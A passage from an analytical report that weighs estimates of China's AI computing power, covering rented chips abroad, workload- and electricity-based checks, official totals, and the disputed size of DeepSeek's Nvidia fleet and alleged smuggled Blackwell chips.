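ChinaTalk calls its estimate of rented chips "the mother of all uncertainties". It simulated the total from ranges for individual projects, mainly in Southeast Asia. The largest unknown is a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk added ranges, based partly on tender documents, for Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in the region and for data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. This multiplier plays the same role as the detection rate in the smuggling estimates, and the evidence for it is no better.

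It is reasonable to give Southeast Asia the most weight, because Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models primarily on rented Nvidia chips there, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It adds that Chinese companies probably also rent chips in the United States, about which much less is known, but prefer other countries because the US government can more easily collect intelligence at home. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) cites an S&P Global report that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of Johor's data center capacity. That figure measures space and power, so it doesn't show which chips the buildings contain.

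*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) instead sets upper and lower bounds on the computing power China rents. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100e of American-designed AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computing power leaves 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI labs use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the remaining buyers lowers the total to 9 million. The lower bound of 670,000 comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported.

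The 9 million figure is everything Chinese companies could rent if no other customer wanted any of it, so it is an upper limit rather than a competing estimate to ChinaTalk's. King thinks the true number is probably around 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. Using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's April total from 2.8 million to 2.5 million H100e.

King's article also implies smaller holdings. It states that renting 1 million H100e would raise China's computing power by at least 80%, which is true only if China's own chips total no more than about 1.25 million H100e. With ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million, the increase would be 56%.

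Chinese companies may also own a large number of chips abroad. In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance to stop exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, after the rules had apparently allowed such exports for about a year. One industry source said hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported this way, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters story. A Nvidia official replied that the company could not have shipped such chips, because a letter from the department required it to get a license. If the chips were exported, ChinaTalk's estimate may already include some of them, because it covers clusters that Chinese companies built abroad.

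ChinaTalk's April estimate of 1.03 million H100e in rented chips was probably too high for that month. In late November 2026, using a newer model, ChinaTalk put rented clusters suitable for training the most advanced models at about 1.2 million H100e and implied that the whole rented pool was not much larger. It also found that data centers in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, had added 0.7 million H100e between January and October. Subtracting that growth leaves only about 0.5 million at the start of the year, so most of the growth would have had to come by April for the earlier estimate to be right.

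Reported deals are also an unreliable guide to what Chinese companies end up renting. In early November, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern.

### Counting workloads instead of chips

The day after its supply-side count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on what Chinese companies and users do with AI. Nick Corvino wrote it separately from Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the first, and they compared results only after both had finished. Both estimates came to 2.8 million H100e.

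| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Inference running continuously | 237,000 |
| Divided by 55% to include idle inference chips | 431,000 |
| Plus chips dedicated to training (128,000) | 559,000 |
| Divided by 20% to include all other chips | 2.8 million |

The 237,000 is a sum of guesses about individual uses. The largest is business use through programming interfaces, at about 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk started from an OpenAI disclosure that about 200 customers each used more than 1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a year and roughly 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Processing those minimums at 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour would take 41,000 H100s running all year. ChinaTalk then added other American providers and assumed Chinese business demand was 40% of the American total. It assigned only about 1,000 H100e to some 300 million casual chatbot users, 30,000 to recommendation algorithms,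 and 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial uses, the number it trusts least.

For training, ChinaTalk took the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised that figure by half, assuming that Chinese labs understate their use. It then assumed several such projects a year at five large companies, plus smaller ones at ten mid-tier labs and five state or military-linked organizations. Adding image, video and self-driving models brought the total to 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that runs four months a year at 80% utilization provides 2,336 hours, so the work requires about 128,000 chips.

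The last step, dividing by ChinaTalk's 20% fleet utilization, matters most because it multiplies the earlier result by five. Fleet utilization is the share of all the chips China has ever bought that is in use at a given moment. The 20% figure comes from conversations and from others' proposed range of 10 to 30%. At 10% China would have 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would have 1.9 million. Varying the 55% as well, within ChinaTalk's range of 40 to 70%, widens the result to between 1.6 and 7.2 million.

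Agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence. Any fleet utilization from about 12 to 31%, which covers almost the whole range ChinaTalk considered plausible, would have put the demand-side result inside the supply-side interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Dividing by 20% also seems to count idle time twice, because ChinaTalk's 559,000 H100e already includes idle chips. The 55% allows for quiet nights and spare capacity, and the training chips are idle for two-thirds of the year. On average, 237,000 H100e are running for inference and 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing the sum of 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published total. ChinaTalk's calculation would be right if the 20% meant the share of chips that companies have put into service at all,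 but then four-fifths of China's chips would be in transit, in storage or in unfinished data centers. That is hard to believe when companies complain of shortages, and even harder for rented chips, since customers have little reason to pay for machines they cannot use.

The estimate of inference can also be challenged as too low. A reader asked ChinaTalk how it fitted with the Chinese government's statement that the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day, which the reader converted to 7.3 million H100e. BOFIT (2026), a publication of the Bank of Finland's research institute, attributes the 140 trillion figure to Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, and dates it to March 2026. The reader's conversion is correct at ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, and it implies that China would need more than twice its entire estimated supply, running continuously,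 just to process text.

The most likely problem is the rate ChinaTalk assumed, which amounts to 222 tokens a second per chip. If the 237,000 H100e in its estimate processed 140 trillion tokens a day, each would handle about 6,800 a second. That is more plausible than it looks, because an official count of token use probably includes the text that users send to a model, and a chip can process many input tokens at once but must generate output tokens one at a time. But if chips process tokens much faster than ChinaTalk assumed, its figure of 50,000 H100e for business use is too high for the number of tokens it is based on, and that number is probably too low. The demand-side total then depends on two large errors offsetting each other.

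### Testing the total against electricity

Electricity offers another check, because chips need power however their owners got them. SemiAnalysis claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China by November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, that figure comes from a model that tracks the production and destinations of AI chips. It therefore doesn't rely on dealer surveys or a guessed detection rate, but converting it into a number of chips requires an assumption about how much power each chip uses.

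The Supermicro case suggests how much power a data center needs beyond the chips' rated power. Grunewald notes that the $2.5 billion worth of servers would have needed over 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's database puts them at 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, so each chip would have needed at least 1,250 watts, about one and a half times the average rated power of that mix.

| Power counted | If all were H200s | If all were B200s |
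|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 2.1 million H100e | 3.8 million H100e |
| 1.5 times the chip's power | 1.4 million H100e | 2.5 million H100e |
| Twice the chip's power | 1.1 million H100e | 1.9 million H100e |

Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, contains only two of these six results, but it covers smuggling only through the end of 2025. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate of 480,000 H100e a year, the median estimate would have grown from 660,000 to about 1.1 million by mid-November 2026, which matches the lowest figure in the table. The claim is compatible with Epoch AI's work if SemiAnalysis counted whole-facility power and most of the chips were Hoppers.

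Nvidia had sold about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by late 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026. For the higher numbers to be right, 12 to 17% of those 12.9 million chips would have to end up in China illegally, counting only the power used by the chips themselves. If each chip needed twice that power, the share would be 6 to 8%.

The two smuggling cases that SemiAnalysis cites as support are much too small to confirm its estimate. The Supermicro case accounts for at most about 7% of the 1.5 gigawatts, even if all the servers went to China. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors allege that 74 B300 servers reached China, which would be about 600 chips at eight per server. SemiAnalysis also says the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion about the scale of smuggling.

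National electricity statistics cannot be used to check the total, because AI chips use too little power to stand out in them. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to City Journal, nearly 300 times the power in SemiAnalysis's claim.

### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes totals for the country's "intelligent computing power" in exaflops (one exaflop is 1,000 petaFLOPS). A reader of ChinaTalk's supply-side article pointed to a speech on the National Data Administration's website that gave a total of 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. Another official total is about 1,882 exaflops.

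Converting these figures requires knowing the numerical precision used, because an H100 reaches about 1 petaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers and 2 with 8-bit numbers.

| Official total | If 16-bit | If 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,590 exaflops | 1.6 million H100e | 0.8 million H100e |
| 1,882 exaflops | 1.9 million H100e | 0.95 million H100e |

The 16-bit reading is more likely. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an earlier official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025 and specifies 16-bit arithmetic. On that reading, the official totals are close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100e for holdings and well below the 2.8 million that includes rented chips. A Chinese survey of domestic data centers would naturally leave out machines in Malaysia.

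The match is less impressive because it is unclear which machines the government counted. The official total doubled from June to December 2025, an increase equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. At Epoch AI's rates for 2025, Huawei's output and smuggled chips would together add at most about 550,000 H100 equivalents in half a year. According to Tao, IDC had projected only 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year. The government may have widened its definition or changed the precision at which it measures computing power. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit figures would by itself double the total, but then almost none of the increase could have come from new chips.

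The official totals may also be higher because they include older processors and graphics cards that ChinaTalk ignored. Whether they include smuggled chips is unclear, though data centers have less reason to hide these from Beijing than from Washington, since selling them inside China is legal. If the government counted all the smuggled chips but no weaker hardware, ChinaTalk's estimate of China's holdings looks about right. If it counted no smuggled chips, its total of 1.6 million should be compared with ChinaTalk's 1.37 million legal and Chinese-made chips, and ChinaTalk's count may be somewhat low.

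### What US officials have said

American officials have access to intelligence that researchers lack, but their public estimates have changed at least as much as the researchers'. The officials' lowest estimate, about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in all of China, dates from July 2025, when Bloomberg reported on plans for dozens of data centers in Xinjiang, in western China. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* cites investment approvals, tenders and company filings that called for nearly 115,000 of these chips. Officials doubted that the operators could get so many, and Invezz (2025) points out that the Xinjiang projects alone would need several times the officials' estimate for the whole country.

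By February 2026 the Commerce Department no longer treated smuggling as marginal. According to The Straits Times' *China has not yet received any Nvidia H200 chips, US official says*, David Peters, the department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House committee that "there is chip smuggling, it is going on" and called it a top priority, but gave no number. In October 2026 officials told Bloomberg that China had smuggled more than 115,000 chips.

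Engadget's account makes clear that 115,000 was the capacity of the data centers planned in western China, not a new count, and that officials now believed smugglers had already brought in at least that many chips. The officials had therefore abandoned their doubts of 2025. If the Commerce Department does agree with SemiAnalysis, its internal estimate is at least six times as high, because even if the chips were all B200s drawing twice their rated power, there would be 750,000 of them.

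Smuggling would have had to rise dramatically after July 2025 for China to go from 25,000 smuggled chips to several hundred thousand, but the alleged Supermicro and Megaspeed purchases largely predate that month or overlap with it. More likely, the officials' figure of 25,000 was too low when they gave it, or it covered only chips they could trace.

Other official numbers from the same period cover only licensed chips, so they don't measure smuggling. According to House records reported by The Korea Times, Washington has approved sales of about 880,000 chips, including AMD's MI325X, to Chinese buyers.

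### Newer totals and the share that is smuggled or rented

Estimates from autumn 2026 are much higher than ChinaTalk's total from April. IFP puts China's computing power at 4.6 million H100e, including 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian-language article based on the South China Morning Post. In ChinaTalk's newer model, rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply, or roughly 1.2 million H100e, which implies a total of about 6 million.

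On 17 November, a week before it published the new figure, ChinaTalk still put the rented share at two-fifths. The share halved because ChinaTalk's estimate of everything else rose from 1.8 million to nearly 5 million, while the number of rented chips did not fall.

New supply explains only part of that rise. Seven months of Huawei production and smuggling at Epoch AI's rates, plus the 40,000 H200s that entered the mainland, would add about 0.8 million H100e and bring holdings to 2.6 million, while IFP's total implies 3.6 million. Counting the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would close more than half of that gap, but ChinaTalk's newer figure would still be well over a million higher than the resulting total. The remaining difference must come from changed assumptions about chips already in China, probably Chinese-made or smuggled ones.

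The newer totals are also a check on ChinaTalk's demand-side forecasts. If inference grew fivefold in 2026, the rate at which ChinaTalk thought global token use was growing, its method would give 11 million H100e by the end of the year, about twice the newer supply estimates. Either demand grew more slowly, or Chinese companies got more work out of each chip, which would mean fleet utilization had risen above 20%.

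Grunewald's November 2026 judgment that smuggled and rented chips "probably make up almost half" of China's computing power fits these estimates fairly well. The two make up 52% of ChinaTalk's April total, or 45% with King's lower figure for rented chips. IFP puts rented chips at nearly a quarter of the supply and smuggled chips at a fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. But Grunewald's figure refers to the computing power China can access, not just the chips physically in the country. Smuggled chips make up about a quarter of those in both ChinaTalk's April count and IFP's.

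## DeepSeek's Hopper chips: from 2,048 to 50,000

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company that makes the V3 and R1 models, presents the problems of counting China's chips on a small scale. In early 2025, news reports said it had either 2,048 chips or 50,000, and had spent either $5.6 million or $1.6 billion. Most of these figures are compatible because they describe three different quantities: the chips used in one training run, all the chips the company can use, and the money it has spent.

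### The V3 training run

DeepSeek's own figures are the smallest. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours. That is 1,361 hours per chip, or about 57 days.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
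| Final adjustments (post-training) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so $5.576 million is what the final run would have cost a customer who rented the chips. DeepSeek says this excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It describes some of that work elsewhere in the same report, including training models of two smaller sizes on about 1 trillion tokens to check that training with 8-bit numbers was accurate enough. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, whose own training is very unlikely to have taken only 5,000 chip-hours.

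Many people found even the chip-hours hard to believe. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares them with the 30.84 million H100 hours, eleven times as many, that Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality. But Llama also uses eleven times as many parameters, or weights, for each token. It uses all 405 billion, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion because it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token.

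A rough calculation supports DeepSeek's figure of 2.664 million chip-hours. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, or 17% of an H800's peak 8-bit speed. Grunewald and Fist assume that an H100 reaches 40% in training, so the reported hours are not suspiciously low. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets 2.5 million chip-hours from its own formulas. It estimates their cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price per chip-hour than DeepSeek did.

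These checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text. They cannot show how many chips ran at once, because 20,480 chips would have supplied the same chip-hours in under six days. They also cannot distinguish H800s from H100s, which have the same arithmetic speed.

The speed of the links between the chips is better evidence on that point. DeepSeek reports 160 gigabytes per second between chips in the same server, which fits the H800's deliberately slowed links and would be far too low for an H100. It also describes reserving 20 processing units on each chip for moving data so that the others could keep calculating. In February 2025 it released some of the software it used for this, which let outsiders inspect it.

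The figure of 2.788 million hours is therefore firm, and the figure of 2,048 chips is nearly as firm, although it comes only from DeepSeek. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) repeats the chip count, but it is also a company paper.

### Other chips that DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek had more chips than those in the V3 cluster. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted them.

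The A100s are the best-documented part of the fleet. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of about 1,250 servers with eight A100s each. The company chose a version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary server slots, and estimated that the cluster cost half as much as one built from Nvidia's own A100 servers. In its tests, the chips reached about 83% of the speed of those in Nvidia's servers. At the usual 0.32 H100e each, 10,000 A100s equal 3,200 H100e, or about 2,600 after adjusting for the lower speed.

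This number is firm because the owners published it with detailed hardware specifications months before the dispute began, and they had no reason to hide a legal purchase. But the chips may be missing from ChinaTalk's national total because Epoch AI's data on Nvidia begin only in 2022.

DeepSeek disclosed more H800s in March 2025, when it published a day's data from the service that runs V3 and R1 for users. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that the service used an average of 1,814 H800s and a peak of 2,224, in 278 servers of eight chips each. DeepSeek therefore had at least 2,224 H800s, and probably more, since it was likely training or testing models on others during that peak.

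R1 is a version of V3 that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek did not disclose what hardware it had used in its January 2025 paper on R1. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), argued that DeepSeek left this out deliberately, because the true figure would reveal that it had more chips than it admitted.

DeepSeek supplied the figure in September 2025, when *Nature* published the paper. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train a preliminary model called R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, which is 5% of what V3 needed and costs $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this is on top of the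 roughly $6 million for the base model.

If the disclosure is accurate, SemiAnalysis was wrong about why the figure was missing, because DeepSeek didn't need a hidden fleet for a run on 512 chips. But the disclosure does not rule out a hidden fleet, because it again covers only the successful runs, plus one experiment with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, for which DeepSeek used A100s.

An and colleagues described all 10,000 of DeepSeek's A100s. A year later, a Reuters story published by CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, wrongly said that DeepSeek was acknowledging for the first time that it owned A100s.

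### SemiAnalysis's estimate of the whole fleet

Patel and colleagues wrote on 31 January 2025 that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s. The free part of the article doesn't give the number of H20s. heise online's *DeepSeek*, which summarizes the analysis, puts it at 30,000 and adds High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s for a total of 60,000 chips.

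| Chip | Number | H100e | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Plausible; DeepSeek has disclosed at least 2,224 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Unsupported by public evidence |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Plausible, but partly on order |
| All Hoppers | 50,000 | 24,500 | |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Firm |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,700 | |

SemiAnalysis showed little evidence for these numbers. The free part of the article cites no contracts, shipping records or named sources for the Hoppers. It mentions job advertisements in which DeepSeek boasted of access to tens of thousands of GPUs, but the A100s alone would largely justify that claim. SemiAnalysis attributes the size of the fleet to delays in tightening the export controls, but explains this only in a later section for subscribers. It refers readers to its Accelerator Model, a paid product, for details. Outsiders cannot check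 the estimate the way they can check V3's chip-hours.

Ten thousand H800s would be about 9% of the H800s in ChinaTalk's count. That is a large share for a small company, but High-Flyer had already bought 10,000 A100s when few others wanted so many, and it had a full year to buy H800s legally.

The H20s are harder to judge because it is unclear how many had arrived. Patel and colleagues describe access to 50,000 Hoppers and further H20 orders, which suggests that the 30,000 H20s were already in use. But according to CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a Georgetown University research center, Patel estimated that DeepSeek had "at least 20,000" Hoppers, half H100s and half H800s, which leaves out the H20s.

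DeepSeek's own data from February 2025 are also evidence against a large stock of working H20s. DeepSeek served its users with H800s, but a company with 30,000 H20s would normally have used those for inference and saved the H800s for training. High-Flyer may have been using some of the H20s, since SemiAnalysis says the two companies share their chips, or many may still have been on order. Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in the previous nine months, so supply was not an obstacle to getting 30,000, which is less than 3% of that total.

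It is also unclear from the word "access" where the chips are. SemiAnalysis says the fleet is somewhat spread out geographically, but also that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers. Any chips abroad would not be part of China's holdings, and any H100s among them need not have been smuggled.

Counting only the 2,224 H800s and 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek has disclosed gives about 5,400 H100e, a fifth of SemiAnalysis's total. Accepting all 10,000 H800s but no H100s or H20s raises this to 13,200. None of these totals includes the smuggled Blackwell chips that DeepSeek allegedly used later, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025).

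### Wang's 50,000 H100s

A week before SemiAnalysis published its estimate, Alexandr Wang said in a CNBC interview that China had significantly more H100s than people thought (Newsio, *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S*, 2025). Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data for AI developers. Zafar, in *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*, quotes Wang's "understanding" that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the export controls. Wang gave no source.

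Wang may have confused H100s with Hoppers, as heise online suggests. Patel and colleagues warned that the 50,000 Hoppers they estimated were not 50,000 H100s "as some have claimed". By their numbers, only a fifth of the chips were H100s, and the whole fleet was equivalent to 24,500 H100s, about half of what Wang alleged.

The difference is smaller for inference than for training. On Grunewald and Fist's assumptions, an H20 does as much inference as an H100, so SemiAnalysis's 50,000 Hoppers would do about as much as 50,000 H100s. In training, they would match only about 26,750 H100s, even ignoring the H800's slower links. However, Wang was talking about banned chips, and the H20 was legal when he spoke.

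Taken literally, his claim is hard to reconcile with other estimates of smuggling. CNAS's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into all of China in 2024, and 50,000 H100s would be more than a third of that. At the $50,000 per chip that buyers paid in large black-market deals, they would have cost $2.5 billion. The claim is unsupported, and the number likely came from confusing H100s with Hopper chips in general.

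### What DeepSeek spent

SemiAnalysis valued the servers for DeepSeek's whole fleet at about $1.6 billion. That is compatible with DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, although many reports implied that one of the two had to be false. The $5.6 million covers less than two months' use of 2,048 chips. Buying those chips at Epoch AI's price of $25,000 to $35,000 per H800 would have cost $51 million to $72 million, excluding the rest of the servers. A company can also own far more chips than it uses in any one run. Ten thousand H800s running for a year provide 87.6 million chip-hours, enough to train V3 thirty-one times.

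Patel and colleagues compare the $5.6 million to one item on a product's list of parts. They note that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had to raise billions, because a lab spends most of its money on experiments, data and staff. Estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The $5.576 million is a reliable figure for the rental value of the final run, but it doesn't measure what it takes to build a company like DeepSeek.

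The $1.6 billion total works out to about $26,700 for each of the 60,000 chips. At Epoch AI's prices, and assuming H100s cost the same as H800s, the chips alone would cost between $0.9 billion and $1.3 billion, so the total is reasonable once the rest of each server is included. But it is an estimate based on assumed chip counts, not a record of payments, so it is only as plausible as those counts and cannot be used as evidence for them. If the H100s do not exist or some of the H20s never arrived, DeepSeek spent less.

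SemiAnalysis gives a further $944 million as the cost of operating the clusters. This must cover several years, even with generous allowances for buildings and maintenance. If each chip needs 1,250 watts, the rate implied by the Supermicro case, 60,000 chips would use about 660 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $66 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek had received $420 million in initial funding from the hedge fund High-Flyer. At Epoch AI's central prices, that would buy about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H20s, with nothing left for servers, electricity or salaries. All 50,000 Hoppers would cost two to three times that amount, even without a black-market premium on the H100s.

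The objection is weak because $420 million was only the initial funding. High-Flyer had paid for the A100s before DeepSeek existed, and it uses the shared chips for its own trading, so part of the cost would fall on its own budget. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that DeepSeek's chief executive has said money was never the company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. He would be unlikely to tell the public about smuggled H100s, but his complaint suggests that DeepSeek could afford more chips than it could get.

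SemiAnalysis is also more cautious about spending than the headlines were, and is "confident" only that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. At Epoch AI's prices, the 10,000 A100s and 10,000 H800s would cost $350 million to $500 million, and the other server parts would probably bring the total above $500 million. Spending on that scale is plausible and requires few H20s and no smuggled chips.

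### The evidence on smuggled H100s

The 10,000 H100s matter most for judging the export controls, because they are the only chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate that Chinese companies could never buy legally. DeepSeek has never acknowledged having any, and no published contract or shipping record shows H100s reaching the company.

But the lack of a trace is weak evidence. If only about a quarter of smuggled chips are discovered, as Epoch AI assumes, most buyers will never appear in a court case or an investigation. Allen told Congress that DeepSeek would have a clear incentive to conceal H100s, since disclosing their use in its data center would amount to admitting a breach of American law. He added that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. But DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, when several networks were already selling H100s in the thousands. A purchase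 of 10,000 would have been 7% of CNAS's median estimate for that year, which is large for one buyer but not impossible.

In June 2025 American officials told Reuters, without giving a number, that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s procured after the export controls took effect, according to CTV News. They may have had intelligence that they could not publish. But officials who believed the July 2025 estimate of about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in all of China could hardly have believed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Even 10,000 would have been two-fifths of the national total.

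Nvidia has rejected the claims each time. Saleem reports in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions* that the company responded to Wang's allegation in January 2025 by calling DeepSeek's work "fully" compliant with the export rules. In June, Nvidia told Reuters that its review indicated DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired" H800s, not H100s, according to Asia Times. In September, it confirmed that the H800s used for R1 had been delivered before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder.

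Nvidia can check its own deliveries, so its account of the H800s is somewhat credible. It is a less reliable source on H100s that a middleman might have resold, and it has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling. It has not said how many H800s DeepSeek received, which would settle whether 10,000 is right.

The House committee's April 2025 report takes its breakdown of 60,000 chips directly from SemiAnalysis, so it doesn't independently confirm SemiAnalysis's estimate. The report also states that DeepSeek reportedly uses "tens of thousands" of chips currently restricted from export, but that number includes the A100s and H800s, which DeepSeek and High-Flyer could have bought before the bans.

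The committee offered one piece of evidence from outside SemiAnalysis. It wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. That overstates the charges, which concern false statements to server makers, not exports to China or DeepSeek. The committee also noted that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained banned chips through Singapore, but the investigation does not establish that it had.

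The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) later obtained internal documents from Nvidia and complained in a letter to the Commerce Department that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train efficiently on H800s. The documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. If Nvidia's staff did work with DeepSeek on its H800s, that is further reason to believe that DeepSeek trained V3 on those chips.

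But the documents do not independently confirm the number of chip-hours. The letter quotes an Nvidia record stating that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same words appear in the abstract of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, so Nvidia's staff probably copied DeepSeek's claim rather than measuring the figure themselves. The letter gives no number of H100s.

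## Claims that DeepSeek and other Chinese labs use Blackwell chips

Since late 2025, journalists, American officials and an independent research group have alleged that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies use Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Smuggling is harder to prove for DeepSeek's Hoppers, because a Hopper in China may be an H800 or H20 that its owner bought legally. Washington has never allowed the sale of B200s or B300s to China, so any in the mainland were almost certainly smuggled. However, Chinese companies can also rent Blackwells abroad, and much of the evidence is consistent with either renting or smuggling.

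### Smuggled Blackwells at DeepSeek

The first detailed allegation came in December 2025, when The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, the story relied on six people familiar with the matter. They said Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested eight-chip servers in Southeast Asia, and that dealers then took the servers apart and reassembled them in China. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives The Information's figure as about 2,000 chips, which would be 250 such servers.

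Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of "phantom data centers" and called the reports "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. The denial is weak evidence against the reports, because in the alleged scheme the servers passed Nvidia's own inspection before they were moved. The Supermicro charges, which followed three months later, do not involve DeepSeek, but the dummy servers in that case make the method easier to believe. Six sources are reasonable support for the claim that DeepSeek had some Blackwells. Support for the reported number is weaker, since The Information's sources are anonymous and nobody has published a document confirming it.

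In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, the official believed the chips were in a data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, but would not say how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

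If the official was right, the chips count toward China's holdings because they are in mainland China. But the claim comes from one unnamed person and doesn't include the number of chips. The official may have had intelligence that reporters could not see, or may have been partly repeating what The Information had already published. According to the story, the model was also about a week from release, but DeepSeek did not release V4 until April.

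### DeepSeek V4 and Huawei

V4's launch drew attention to Huawei instead, with headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* that could easily give the impression that DeepSeek had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an analysis by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, found no disclosure of Ascend training in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports. It also found no public indication of the training chips in more than 40% of the cases it examined, so a missing disclosure is not evidence that a company is hiding banned hardware.

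Before launching V4, DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers early access for performance testing but withheld it from Nvidia and AMD, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*. On release day, Huawei demonstrated that its Ascend chips could run the model, as SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* reports. That demonstration was of inference, which doesn't show which chips trained the model. Nor does the early access, because a chipmaker needs it to prepare its software for a finished model, whatever chips were used in training. SemiAnalysis also found that V4-Pro, the larger version, worked well on Nvidia chips from the start with open-source software.

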